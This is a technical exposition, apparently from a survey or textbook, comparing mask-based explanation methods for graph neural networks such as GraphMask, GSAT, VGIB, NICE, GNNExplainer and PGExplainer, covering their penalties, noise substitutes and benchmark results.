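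Suppose closing an important edge raises the divergence by 0.2, closing a minor edge raises it by 0.01, and the tolerance is 0.03. Closing either edge lowers the count by 1, so closing the important edge is worthwhile only while $\lambda$ is below 5, and closing the minor edge is worthwhile while $\lambda$ is below 100. With both closed, the divergence is 0.21 and $\lambda$ rises. Once $\lambda$ passes 5, the important edge reopens, the divergence drops to 0.01, and $\lambda$ begins to fall. $\lambda$ then hovers around 5. At the balance point, the important edge is open in nine draws out of ten, which makes the average divergence equal the tolerance, $0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.03$.

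Schlichtkrull and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.03 on every task. They found that the multiplier needed its own optimiser, with a learning rate of 0.01 compared with 0.0001 for the gates. That optimiser, RMSProp, divides each slope by its recent typical size, so a persistent violation moves $\lambda$ by about 0.01 per step regardless of the violation's size. They also added the gates gradually, from the top layer down.

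In a question-answering network, GraphMask kept only 27% of the edges, and accuracy changed by 0.4%. In two networks that identify who did what to whom in a sentence, it kept only 4% and 16% of the messages, and the F1 score fell by less than 1% in both.

However, the formula uses one multiplier for the whole dataset, so the tolerance applies to the average divergence. If nine graphs' outputs don't change, the tenth's can move by 0.3 and the average will still be within the tolerance. Anyone explaining that tenth prediction needs to check its masked output separately.

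### From the information bottleneck to a trainable loss

A size penalty is based on the assumption that good explanations are small. Miao and colleagues object that relevant patterns vary in size, and give solubility as an example. The groups that make a molecule soluble, such as OH and NH₂, are small, but those that make it insoluble range from a single chlorine atom to a C₁₀H₉ group. A penalty that suits one molecule may therefore cut away part of the pattern in another.

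Their method, GSAT, starts instead from the information bottleneck. With $G$ for the input graph, $S$ for the sampled subgraph and $Y$ for the label, it seeks to minimise

$$-I(S;Y) + \beta\, I(S;G)$$

Here $\beta$ is the weight of the compression term, not the temperature of the Concrete distribution. Neither mutual information term can be computed directly, because $I(S;Y)$ requires the true probability of each label given a subgraph, and $I(S;G)$ requires the probability of each subgraph across all possible input graphs. The derivation therefore replaces each term with a bound.

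For the label term, let $P_\theta(Y \mid S)$ be the classifier's prediction. Then

$$I(S;Y) = H(Y) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log P_\theta(Y \mid S)\right] + \mathbb{E}_S\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(Y \mid S)\,\|\,P_\theta(Y \mid S)\big)\right]$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so dropping the last term leaves a lower bound. The bound gets tighter as the classifier improves. $H(Y)$ does not depend on the mask, so maximising the bound means maximising the average log-probability of the correct label, which is the same as minimising the usual cross-entropy.

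For the compression term, let $P_\phi(S \mid G)$ be the extractor's distribution over subgraphs, and let $Q(S)$ be any fixed distribution, called the prior. Then

$$I(S;G) = \mathbb{E}_G\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_\phi(S \mid G)\,\|\,Q(S)\big)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\big(P(S)\,\|\,Q(S)\big)$$

Dropping the subtracted term gives an upper bound, whatever the choice of $Q$. Together the two bounds yield the training loss:

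$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log P_\theta(Y \mid S)\right] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_G\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_\phi(S \mid G)\,\|\,Q(S)\big)\right]$$

Miao and colleagues choose a prior that ignores the input's edges and switches on each possible edge independently with the same probability $r$. The extractor's gates are independent too, so the KL divergence splits into one term per edge, plus a constant that training cannot change:

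$$\sum_{e} \Big[-H(p_e) - p_e\log r - (1-p_e)\log(1-r)\Big]$$

Here $p_e$ is the keep probability of edge $e$, and $H(p_e)$ is the entropy of its gate.

The bound can be very loose. If the extractor dropped every edge of every graph, the subgraph would contain no information about which edges the input had, yet the penalty would be at its maximum whenever $r$ is above 0.5. The penalty measures how far each gate has moved from $r$, which is only a proxy for the information the subgraph keeps.

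### A penalty that rewards randomness

At $r = 0.7$, the usual setting, one gate costs:

| Keep probability | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.36 |

Dropping an edge for certain costs more than three times as much as keeping it for certain, and the cheapest gate is one that stays random. An algebraic rearrangement shows how this relates to the counting penalties:

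$$\mathrm{KL} = -H(p) + p\log\frac{1-r}{r} - \log(1-r)$$

The middle term is an L1 penalty whose weight depends on $r$. At $r = 0.1$ the weight is +2.20, so keeping edges raises this term. At $r = 0.5$ it is zero, and at $r = 0.7$ it is −0.85, so keeping edges lowers the term. The entropy is subtracted here but added in GNNExplainer's loss, so here it holds gates back from 0 and 1 rather than pushing them towards either value.

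A gate therefore moves away from 0.7 only if the move improves the classifier's predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. When an edge matters to the label, losing it in 30% of draws hurts the prediction, so training raises its keep probability towards 1. The gates of irrelevant edges stay near 0.7 because nothing offsets the penalty. The explanation consists of the edges that training has stopped dropping at random. A sampled subgraph is not an explanation, because at this setting it also includes about 70% of the irrelevant edges.

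The four-node network makes the contrast concrete. Let the loss be 1 whenever a draw loses the label, and give each penalty a weight of 0.2. Minimising the expected total produces these keep probabilities:

| Edge | Contribution to readout | Counting penalty | KL penalty, $r = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| c–d | 7 | 1 | 0.96 |
| a–c | 3 | 0 | 0.73 |
| b–c | 2 | 0 | 0.73 |
| a–b | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |

The penalty that counts edges keeps only c–d. The KL penalty also ranks c–d first, but its mask still reflects that a–c and b–c together can replace c–d. Edge a–b can never decide the label, so its gate stays exactly at the prior, 0.7. The gate probabilities should be compared with that prior rather than with 0, and a cut-off at 0.5 would keep all four edges.

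When a graph contains a lot of evidence for a prediction, the KL penalty may not single out any of it. Suppose the rule is "the graph contains an edge" and the graph has 30 edges. With every gate at 0.7, the chance of dropping all 30 edges is practically zero, so raising any of the gates would barely help the prediction. A counting penalty would return one arbitrary edge. Thirty equal scores are less satisfying to look at, but they describe the rule better because any edge satisfies it.

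The KL penalty doesn't always prevent arbitrary choices. Suppose a molecule has two nitro groups, each with its own separately trained gate, and the loss is 1 if both groups are missing. With a penalty weight of 0.2, both gates settle at about 0.84. With a weight of 0.01, the best solution has one gate at almost exactly 1 and the other at 0.70, which makes the second group look irrelevant. Miao and colleagues set the weight to one divided by the number of edges, which is 0.033 for a molecule with 30 bonds. In this toy case, that weight is still low enough for the best solution to favour one group arbitrarily, although a shared extractor would tend to give two similar groups similar scores.

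That weight also makes the total penalty an average over edges, so keeping every edge with probability 1 adds only 0.36 to the loss at $r = 0.7$, regardless of the graph's size. For comparison, guessing between two equally likely classes gives a cross-entropy of 0.69.

Miao and colleagues start training with $r = 0.9$ and lower it by 0.1 every ten epochs (passes through the training data), so the classifier first learns from nearly complete graphs. They stop at 0.5 for BA-2Motifs and Mutag and at 0.7 for the other datasets. Values of $r$ between 0.5 and 0.9 often worked best in their tests. When $r$ was near zero, where the KL term becomes a steep size penalty, the explanations often got worse or varied more between runs.

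### The same objective without randomness

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2020) applied the information bottleneck to choosing a subgraph before GSAT did, in *Graph Information Bottleneck for Subgraph Recognition*. They maximise $I(Y;S) - \beta I(G;S)$, the objective that GSAT starts from. But their selector, which defines what they call the IB-subgraph, involves no sampling, and that changes what the compression term favours.

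Mutual information can be written as $I(S;G) = H(S) - H(S \mid G)$. If the input graph fully determines the subgraph, then $H(S \mid G)$ is zero, and the selector can reduce the mutual information only by making the selected subgraphs less varied across the dataset. As Miao and colleagues point out, this tends to favour small subgraphs, because there are fewer of them. Ignoring node features, 34 different graphs have five nodes, so a selector that always returns five nodes has an entropy of at most 3.5 nats. For ten nodes there are about 12 million graphs, and the maximum is 16.3 nats. Large subgraphs can still have low entropy, since a selector that returned the same large pattern every time would have zero entropy. GSAT can also lower $I(S;G)$ by adding noise that raises $H(S \mid G)$, which does not require a small subgraph.

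Yu and colleagues also decided against a prior, on the grounds that a reasonable one for subgraphs is hard to find. They estimate the mutual information with an extra network $T$ that scores pairs of graphs and subgraphs:

$$I(S;G) \geq \mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}\left[T(G,S)\right] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}\left[e^{T(G,S)}\right]$$

A matched pair is a graph with its own subgraph, and a mismatched pair is a graph with another graph's subgraph. An inner loop trains $T$ to make the right side as large as possible. An outer loop then updates the selector and the classifier to make the estimate small while keeping the label predictable. The estimate is a lower bound, so if $T$ is too weak to detect a connection between the graph and the subgraph, the estimate can be low while the information is high. GSAT uses an upper bound, so a low total guarantees little information, provided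 the total includes the constant.

The inner loop is slow. Miao and colleagues needed about 150 hours to train the method for 100 epochs on a dataset of molecules tested against HIV, compared with about 15 minutes for GSAT.

The selector gives each node a probability of belonging to the subgraph and weights the node's vector by it. Poor starting values can leave every node near one half, so Yu and colleagues add a connectivity loss:

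$$\left\|\mathrm{Norm}(C^\top A\, C) - I_2\right\|_F$$

Each row of $C$ holds one node's probabilities of being inside and outside the subgraph. $I_2$ is the two-by-two identity matrix, and the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. The loss is small when few edges connect selected nodes to unselected ones. In the four-node graph, if a, b and c are selected, six of their seven edge ends belong to edges between selected nodes. The loss stabilises training, but it reintroduces an assumption about the explanation's shape by discouraging scattered pieces.

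The information term seems to help. On molecules predicted to act on a dopamine receptor, Yu and colleagues compared the predicted probability of activity for each molecule with that for its subgraph. The average difference was 0.06 with the full objective, 0.15 without the connectivity loss and 0.21 without the information term. The reduced versions were so unstable that they tried several starting points to get results, so these figures may understate the gap between the reduced versions and the full objective.

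### GSAT with parts removed

Miao and colleagues tested GSAT on Spurious-Motif with the penalty removed, with the sampling removed, and with both removed. Without sampling, each edge's message is simply multiplied by its keep probability. The table gives the explanation AUC for a graph isomorphism network:

| Version | $b = 0.5$ | $b = 0.7$ | $b = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full GSAT | 79.8 | 74.1 | 72.0 |
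| No penalty | 66.0 | 65.9 | 66.3 |
| No sampling | 59.6 | 55.8 | 55.3 |
| Neither | 63.4 | 60.6 | 66.2 |

The penalty is useful only when messages are randomly deleted. The version that keeps the penalty but removes the sampling performs worst. Multiplying a message by 0.7 hides nothing from the classifier, so without sampling the KL term only pulls the weights towards a common value, which blurs the ranking without limiting what the classifier receives.

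The size of the penalty's own effect is less certain. At $b = 0.9$ it adds 5.7 points, but Chen, Bian and colleagues reported an AUC of 65.3 for full GSAT in their comparison, 6.7 points below the score here. The penalty also doesn't reliably help prediction. Removing it raised test accuracy from 44.2% to 49.8% at $b = 0.9$ but lowered it from 51.9% to 46.0% at $b = 0.5$.

Miao and colleagues repeated the test with principal neighbourhood aggregation, a GNN design that combines several ways of aggregating messages. The effects on the explanations were smaller. At $b = 0.5$ the AUC was 83.3 for full GSAT, 82.0 without the penalty and 79.7 without sampling, but the scores without the penalty varied between runs by more than these gaps. At $b = 0.9$ the same scores were 88.7, 80.5 and 80.2. Sampling mattered more for accuracy, which fell from 68.7% to 51.9% at $b = 0.5$ when they removed sampling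 but kept the penalty.

They also replaced the KL term with an L1 penalty while keeping the sampling. They tried L1 weights from 0.00001 to 1 and values of $r$ from 0.1 to 0.9, and the KL term gave consistently better explanations on all three versions of Spurious-Motif. They plotted the scores but didn't list them. The result fits the poorer performance at low $r$, since an L1 penalty and a low $r$ both push gates towards 0. The networks classified only about half of the graphs correctly, so none of these scores is strong evidence of faithfulness.

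### The same prior on interactions over time

The Bernoulli prior remains in use in *ST-TGExplainer* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which applies it to temporal graphs. Each edge in these graphs is an interaction with a time stamp, such as an email or an edit to a web page, and the task is to predict whether two nodes will interact at a given time. The model collects the most recent interactions of either node and gives each one a gate. It uses the same sum of KL terms as GSAT for the penalty, and the same settings for $r$, which starts at 0.9 and drops by 0.1 every ten epochs to 0.7.

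The new part splits the kept interactions into repeated contacts and new or rare ones. A small network turns the number of times a pair has interacted into a weight between 0 and 1, which divides each interaction between the two groups. A further loss penalises information that the groups share once the label is known. The KL term does not strictly limit the information in both groups, although Chen, Zheng and colleagues argue that it does. They reason that both groups are computed from the masked subgraph, and that processing cannot add information about the input. But the model counts interactions over the whole sampled history, including those that the mask drops, so some information can bypass the mask. If two people exchanged five emails and the mask keeps one, the weight on that email can still reflect all five.

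The evaluation keeps only the top-ranked interactions, up to 30% of the history, and measures how often the prediction stays the same. Removing the compression penalty lowered this score substantially, while removing the loss that separates the groups mainly reduced prediction accuracy. On a network of student messages, the full model scored 96.0, against 87.1 for the best earlier methods. A version that predicted from the unsplit subgraph scored 88.1, so most of the improvement came from the split. On Wikipedia edits, the unsplit version scored 88.6, below the 90.2 of an earlier post-hoc explainer. The comparison is imperfect because the post-hoc methods explained a different network.

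On the Wikipedia data, both prediction and explanation were best with a penalty weight of around 0.1 and got worse at higher weights, probably because a stronger penalty also removes useful evidence.

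## What to put in place of a removed edge or node

When a gate closes, the receiving node still has to compute a value. In the four-node network of the first section, node c receives 1 from a, 0 from b and 5 from d. Suppose c averages these messages instead of adding them, so its value is 2. If the gate turns d's message into 0, the average is about 0.33. If we delete the edge and average the two remaining messages, it is 0.5. If we replace d's message with a typical message of 2, it is 1.

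All three choices hide d's message, but the network may respond differently to each. If the probability of the label falls after the substitution, the prediction may have depended on that message, or the substitute may have produced an input unlike anything in the training data. This mismatch is called distribution shift, and the choice of substitute determines how much of it a mask causes.

### Zeros and learned baselines

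The usual choice is to multiply the message $m_e$ on edge $e$ by its gate $z_e$:

$$\tilde{m}_e = z_e\, m_e$$

In a network that sums its messages, a gate of 0 has the same effect as deleting the edge, so the output is easy to interpret as the prediction for a smaller graph. But the smaller graph may be unrealistic. For example, removing most of a molecule's bonds leaves something that is no longer a molecule, and the network never learned what to predict for it.

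Schlichtkrull and colleagues point out that an edge can matter solely because it affects normalisation. In the averaging example, b sends c a message of 0, yet deleting that edge raises c's average from 2 to 3, because c divides by two instead of three. Networks that add messages have a similar problem. If every node in the training data received at least ten messages of about 2, the network has been trained only on sums of about 20 or more. Keeping two of ten messages and zeroing the rest gives a sum of about 4, which may change the prediction even if the other eight carried no useful information.

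GraphMask therefore replaces a dropped message with a learned vector $b^{(k)}$, called a baseline:

$$\tilde{m}_{u,v}^{(k)} = z_{u,v}^{(k)}\, m_{u,v}^{(k)} + \left(1 - z_{u,v}^{(k)}\right) b^{(k)}$$

All edges in layer $k$ share one baseline. With a baseline of 2 in the example above, the sum stays near 20 however many uninformative messages the mask replaces. Masking an edge now tests whether the network needs that edge's particular message, rather than whether it needs the edge at all.

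A learned baseline can also produce the predicted class by itself. The toy graph's four edges carry eight messages, one in each direction per edge. If we fit the baseline to this graph alone, a value of 0.6 gives a readout of $8 + 8 \times 0.6 = 12.8$, which exceeds the threshold of 12. The network then predicts class 1 with every gate closed, so the explanation is empty. Training on many graphs from both classes makes this harder, because the same vector has to preserve class 1 in some graphs and the other class in others. It can still happen, since a graph with more dropped edges receives more copies of the baseline.

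### Gaussian noise with matched statistics

A fixed substitute is the same every time, so a network can respond to it in a systematic way. Random noise avoids this. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, developed the idea for image networks. They take the values $h$ computed at an intermediate layer and blend each one with noise:

$$z = \lambda h + (1-\lambda)\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2)$$

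Here $\lambda$ is a soft gate between 0 and 1, and $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of that feature, estimated from data. Only adding noise to $h$ would increase the variance that the later layers receive. The method therefore weakens the signal as the noise grows, and a fully closed gate leaves pure noise with the feature's usual mean and variance.

When $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, the match is imperfect. For a constant $\lambda$ of 0.5, the variance of $z$ is $0.25\sigma^2 + 0.25\sigma^2$, half the original. Schulz and colleagues caution that the mean can also shift, because the gate and the feature both depend on the image.

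The noise also makes it possible to count information in bits. With the same bound as in the previous section, and $\mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2)$ as the prior, the penalty for one feature is

$$-\ln(1-\lambda) + \frac{1}{2}\left[(1-\lambda)^2 + \lambda^2\,\frac{(h-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}\right] - \frac{1}{2}$$

For a feature one standard deviation from its mean, this is 0 at $\lambda = 0$, 0.64 bits at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 3.2 bits at $\lambda = 0.9$. At $\lambda = 1$ it is infinite, because a number sent without noise can carry unlimited detail.

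If a region of the image scores zero bits and the prediction stays the same, the network can make this prediction without that region. Schulz and colleagues caution that the network may still use the region when there is no noise. The guarantee covers only what is sufficient for the prediction, so hindsight bias remains possible. For example, they note that their method may discard some of the evidence when an image shows several objects of the same class.

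Schlichtkrull and colleagues adapted this method to graphs, with one gate per message and noise statistics taken from all messages in the same layer. Computing these statistics over the whole training set worked better than computing them for each graph. They tested the method on a network that classifies graphs by whether they have more edges of one colour than of another, so the edges it uses are known exactly. The noise method found 52% of these edges with 55% precision, while GraphMask found all of them with 99% precision. The two methods also differ in their gates and penalties, so this result doesn't show that a learned baseline is better than noise.

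### The variational graph information bottleneck

Yu, Cao and He (2022), in *Improving Subgraph Recognition With Variational Graph Information Bottleneck*, use noise to avoid the slow inner loop of the earlier graph information bottleneck. Their method, VGIB, first runs a GNN over the whole graph to get a vector $h_j$ for each node. A small network turns each vector into a keep probability $p_j$, and the vector is then either kept or replaced:

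$$z_j = \lambda_j h_j + (1-\lambda_j)\,\epsilon_j, \qquad \lambda_j \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_j), \qquad \epsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2)$$

During training, a Concrete gate replaces the Bernoulli gate. Yu, Cao and He take the noise's mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ from the node vectors of the same graph because they worry that arbitrary noise would destroy the graph's meaning.

The penalty follows from what the readout does to the noise. Take a sum readout over $m$ nodes and a single feature. For given gates, the sum is a constant plus independent Gaussian noise, so it is also Gaussian. Its mean is $m\mu + \sum_j \lambda_j(h_j - \mu)$, and its variance is $\sigma^2\sum_j(1-\lambda_j)^2$. If noise replaced every node, the mean would be $m\mu$ and the variance $m\sigma^2$. VGIB uses this second distribution as the prior. Writing

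$$A = \sum_j (1-\lambda_j)^2, \qquad B = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_j \lambda_j (h_j - \mu)$$

and inserting the two Gaussians into the formula for the KL divergence gives

$$\mathrm{KL} = -\frac{1}{2}\ln A + \frac{A}{2m} + \frac{B^2}{2m} + \frac{1}{2}\ln m - \frac{1}{2}$$

The last two terms don't depend on the gates, so we can drop them during training. $A$ measures how much noise the readout contains, and $B$ measures how far the kept nodes shift the sum from what noise alone would give. The compression penalty is the average of this expression over graphs and gate draws, and estimating it requires no extra network.

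The node values 3, 3, 8 and 7 from the toy network have a mean of 5.25 and a standard deviation of 2.28. With strict on/off gates, the penalty including the constants is:

| Nodes kept | Penalty |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| c | 0.20 |
| a and c | 0.10 |
| c and d | 0.58 |
| a, b and d | 0.50 |
| all | infinite |

Keeping both a and c, rather than c alone, halves the penalty, because a lies below the mean and c above it, so their deviations nearly cancel in the sum. The penalty limits information in the readout, not in the individual nodes. With many features, the deviations are less likely to cancel in all of them at once. Yu, Cao and He assume that the readout loses no information about the noisy graph, but acknowledge that this is not strictly true.

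Taking the noise statistics from the same graph causes a more serious problem. The upper bound in the previous section holds for a fixed prior, but this prior changes with the input. When noise replaces all four toy nodes, the penalty is zero, although the noise still contains information about the graph's average node value. The noisy readout is centred on the original readout, $4 \times 5.25 = 21$, with a standard deviation of 4.56. In about 98% of draws it exceeds the threshold of 12, and the network keeps its label even though every node is supposed to be hidden. Computing the statistics over the whole training set would prevent this.

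A node's information can also reach the readout through its neighbours. VGIB adds noise after message passing, when c's vector already includes the 5 that d sent. Replacing d's vector with noise leaves that 5 in c's vector, so a low score for d is weak evidence that the network did not use d.

VGIB trained much faster than the earlier bottleneck on a set of drug-like molecules, taking 147 seconds instead of 1,713. Its explanations improved less. Yu, Cao and He measured the gap between each molecule's drug-likeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that of its selected subgraph. The average gap fell from 0.38 to 0.32, with a standard deviation of 0.12 in both cases. All the molecules scored at least 0.85, so a gap of 0.32 means that the subgraph has lost much of the property it is meant to explain. *Interpretable Prototype-based Graph Information Bottleneck* (2023) uses the same kind of node-level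 noise to extract a subgraph before learning prototypes, or typical examples.

### Removing a point or blurring its position

For some data, it is unclear what "removing" a node should mean. A particle detector, for example, records points in space, and a point may matter because it exists or because of where it lies. *Interpretable Geometric Deep Learning via Learnable Randomness Injection* (Miao, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduces a separate test for each possibility. Both tests build a graph by joining each point to its nearest neighbours, then train the classifier together with the noise.

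The Bernoulli version removes point $v$ and its edges with probability $1-p_v$. It uses GSAT's loss, applied to points instead of edges, with a prior of 0.5 or 0.7. A keep probability $p_v$ near 1 indicates that the point's existence matters.

The Gaussian version removes nothing. It moves each point by a random amount drawn from $\mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma_v)$, where the learned $3 \times 3$ matrix $\Sigma_v$ sets how much noise the point receives in each direction. The penalty is now

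$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(0,\Sigma_v)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma I)\big) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_v)}{\sigma} - 3 - \ln\frac{|\Sigma_v|}{\sigma^3}\right]$$

in which $\sigma$ is the default variance, $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries and $|\Sigma_v|$ is the determinant. Cutting the variance to a quarter in all three directions costs 0.95, while cutting it in only one direction costs 0.32. Training therefore reduces the noise only in directions where precision helps the prediction. A small determinant marks a point whose location matters.

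Miao, Luo and colleagues rebuild the neighbour graph after moving the points, because the original edges record which points were close together and would reveal the positions that the noise is supposed to hide. Choosing neighbours is also not differentiable, so they weight each new edge by a smooth function that decreases with distance.

On simulated particle collisions, the networks had to detect a decay into two muons, and the expected explanation was the set of points the muons left behind. Across three network designs, the AUC was 93 to 95 for the Gaussian version and 79 to 90 for the Bernoulli version. Shifting a point along a particle's track should affect the prediction less than shifting it sideways, so the learned noise should be largest along the track. The direction with the most noise was on average within 5 to 8 degrees of the particle's true direction of travel, while a gradient-based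 method was off by 19 to 39 degrees.

The Bernoulli version instead did better on proteins that bind drug molecules, where the expected explanation was the binding site. Its AUC was 55 to 60, while the Gaussian version's was 50 to 54, barely above guessing. But 68% to 73% of the Bernoulli version's 20 highest-scoring points were in the binding site, compared with 45% of random points. Neither kind of noise noticeably reduced the classifiers' accuracy.

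### Messages that shrink

A post-hoc explainer can't train the network to handle the values it substitutes for removed edges or nodes. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, argue that multiplication fails in this setting even when the mask is right. For each molecule, they opened the gates in the annotated subgraph and closed all others by multiplication. The network's internal representation of the graph still moved clearly away from the original, so a bad choice of edges can't be the only cause of such shifts.

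They trace the shift to the size of the messages. They define a layer's message scale as the average squared length of its messages. If edge $e$ carries a share $\eta_e$ of the scale and has gate $\rho_e$, multiplication leaves the fraction

$$\frac{S_{\text{masked}}}{S_{\text{original}}} = 1 - \sum_e (1-\rho_e^2)\,\eta_e$$

A gate of 0.5 on an edge that carries 30% of the scale removes $0.75 \times 0.3 = 0.225$ of it, so at most 77.5% remains. If the edge has the same share in three layers, at most $0.775^3$ remains, or about 47%. A strict mask removes much more. The annotated groups in the mutagenicity data cover 3.8% of the edges on average, so keeping only those groups would remove 96% of the scale in the first layer if all messages were equally long.

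The proof holds each layer's inputs fixed, so the product over layers combines direct effects and doesn't predict the scale of a real network's third layer. A normalisation step, for example, could restore some of what was lost. In the measurements, though, the gap persisted or widened with depth in two GNN designs.

Whether the shrinkage is an error depends on the aim of the explanation. Removing an edge from a real graph also removes its message, and a network that adds up messages may legitimately use their total. Luo, Yin and colleagues accept that shrinkage is natural if the aim is to simulate deletion, but they object to interpreting the resulting change in the prediction as the value of the edge's information.

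### Random directions of the same length

Their explainer, NICE, keeps the length of a message and randomises its direction. It draws $\epsilon_e$ uniformly from all vectors as long as $m_e$ and mixes the two:

$$\tilde{m}_e = \sqrt{\rho_e}\, m_e + \sqrt{1-\rho_e}\;\epsilon_e$$

The noise is equally likely to point in opposite directions, so its average dot product with $m_e$ is zero. The expected squared length is therefore $\rho_e\|m_e\|^2 + (1-\rho_e)\|m_e\|^2 = \|m_e\|^2$ for every gate value. Without the square roots, mixing with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, as Schulz and colleagues do, would halve the expected squared length.

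NICE then searches for the smallest total gate value that preserves the original label. In each training step it draws 16 sets of noise and measures how far the log-probability of that label falls, counting increases as zero. The loss is the sum of the average fall, a tenth of the standard deviation of the falls, and an L1 penalty on the gates. The standard deviation term penalises masks that work for only some of the noise draws.

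The gates are not the final scores. A gate records how far NICE restored a message, which is not the same as how much the restoration helped. NICE therefore raises all gates together from 0 to their learned values $\rho^\star$ and adds up each edge's contribution along the way:

$$s_e = -\rho_e^\star\int_0^1 \frac{\partial R}{\partial \rho_e}\bigg|_{\rho = t\rho^\star} dt$$

Here $R$ is the average fall plus the standard-deviation term. The scores of all edges add up to the reduction in $R$ between full noise and the learned mask.

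Luo, Yin and colleagues tested NICE on eight molecular classification tasks with annotated patterns, such as benzene rings or nitro groups. For each task, they explained a separate graph isomorphism network, and these networks had accuracies between 92% and 100%. NICE had the highest AUC on all eight tasks, averaging 84.0, compared with 76.4 for ConfExplainer, the next best on average. The top 30% of edges ranked by NICE included 76.7% of the annotated edges, compared with 68.1% for ConfExplainer. NICE's lead over the next-best method on each task ranged from 1.5 AUC points on mutagenicity to 13.4 on detecting large rings.

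Luo, Yin and colleagues never ran the method with multiplication in place of noise, so much of the improvement could come from the new loss or the new scores rather than from the noise.

They did compare the two substitutes directly on fixed subgraphs. The table gives the average fall in the log-probability of the original label when the mask keeps either the annotated bonds or the same number of random bonds:

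| Task | Multiplication, annotated | Multiplication, random | Noise, annotated | Noise, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rings | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Large rings | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Benzene | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Alkane and carbonyl | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

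Their headline figures, a 70.9% smaller shift in the representation and a 78.8% smaller fall in the prediction, are averages over the first two tasks with the annotated bonds. On the other four tasks, noise kept the representation at least as close to the original as multiplication did, but it hurt the prediction more in six of eight comparisons.

They see it as an advantage of noise that, on the first two tasks, it also preserves the prediction when the mask keeps random bonds. This advantage is doubtful, because an explainer learns which edges matter from the difference between good and bad masks, so the prediction should suffer when the mask keeps the wrong bonds. By that standard the two substitutes do equally well. Each preserves the label better for the annotated bonds than for random ones on only three of the six tasks, and many of the gaps are smaller than the variation between molecules.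 The networks may not rely on the annotated patterns alone, or both substitutes may disturb the networks too much for the comparison to be informative.

### Noise can be unfamiliar too

A message with a random direction may be unlike any the network received in training, even if it has the usual length. Many GNN layers end by setting negative numbers to zero, so the messages sent from them have no negative entries, but about half the entries of a random direction are negative. The network's response to such a message is no more reliable than its response to a missing edge.

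NICE keeps individual messages from shrinking, but their sum can still shrink when a node adds them up. The sum of four identical messages of length 1 has a squared length of 16. The sum of four random vectors of length 1 has an expected squared length of only 4, because they partly cancel. The length of each message also passes through a closed gate unchanged, so if nitrogen atoms send longer messages than carbon atoms, the network can still tell them apart when every direction is random.

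Other explainers try to make the whole masked graph resemble the training data, rather than changing what replaces each removed edge or node. MixupExplainer combines the explanatory subgraph with parts of another graph, and ProxyExplainer generates a realistic substitute graph and gives that to the network. In the comparison by Luo, Yin and colleagues, ProxyExplainer had an average AUC of 65.4, compared with 73.8 for PGExplainer, which makes no such correction.

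VGIB and Learnable Randomness Injection train the classifier on noisy graphs, so these graphs fall within its training distribution. But the resulting explanation applies to that classifier, and one trained without noise may rely on different parts of the graph.

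## Fitting a mask to one graph or learning one rule for many

One way to obtain a mask for a trained network is to fit new gate values to each prediction. The other is to train a small gate network on many graphs, then use it to set the gates on new graphs. The second method is much faster once the gate network is trained. The two methods can select very different edges for the same prediction.

### GNNExplainer fits a new mask each time

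GNNExplainer, which Ying and colleagues published in 2019, explains one prediction as follows:

1. Take the part of the graph that can affect the prediction.
2. Give each edge $e$ a trainable number $M_e$ and compute its gate as $\sigma(M_e)$.
3. Multiply each edge by its gate and run the trained network on the weighted graph.
4. Compute the loss, which is minus the log-probability of the original label plus the size and entropy penalties.
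5. Adjust the numbers $M_e$ by gradient descent and return to step 3, for 100 to 300 rounds.
6. Remove the edges with the lowest gates. For a node's label, keep the connected piece that contains the node. For a graph's label, keep the largest connected piece.

Ying and colleagues interpret the gates as probabilities, but their procedure never samples edges as on or off. Training doesn't determine the size of the explanation. In step 6, they choose a number of edges to keep and use the highest cut-off that leaves that many. They chose the size of the planted motif for synthetic graphs and 10 for real ones.

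To explain a whole class of nodes, GNNExplainer first fits a mask to each node separately. It then picks a typical node, aligns the other explanations with that node's explanation, and takes the median as a prototype. The masks are already fitted by this point, so combining them can't influence any individual mask.

### PGExplainer trains one gate network

PGExplainer, the 2020 method of Luo and colleagues, replaces the separate numbers $M_e$ with the output of a small neural network. Its trainable parameters $\Psi$ are the same for every edge of every graph:

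$$\omega_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}_\Psi\left([z_i; z_j]\right) \ \text{for a graph's label}, \qquad \omega_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}_\Psi\left([z_i; z_j; z_v]\right) \ \text{for the label of node } v$$

Here $z_i$ is the vector of node $i$ after the trained network's last layer, and the semicolons join vectors end to end. Node classification needs the extra vector $z_v$ because an edge can matter to one node's label and not to another's. The procedure is:

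1. Run the trained network on all the training graphs and store its final node vectors and predictions.
2. For each graph, compute the scores $\omega_{ij}$ and draw Concrete gates from them.
3. Run the trained network on the gated graph and compute the cross-entropy between its new and original predictions, plus the penalties.
4. Update $\Psi$ and return to step 2, for 30 passes through the training graphs.
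5. To explain a new graph, compute its node vectors and scores once and rank the edges by score.

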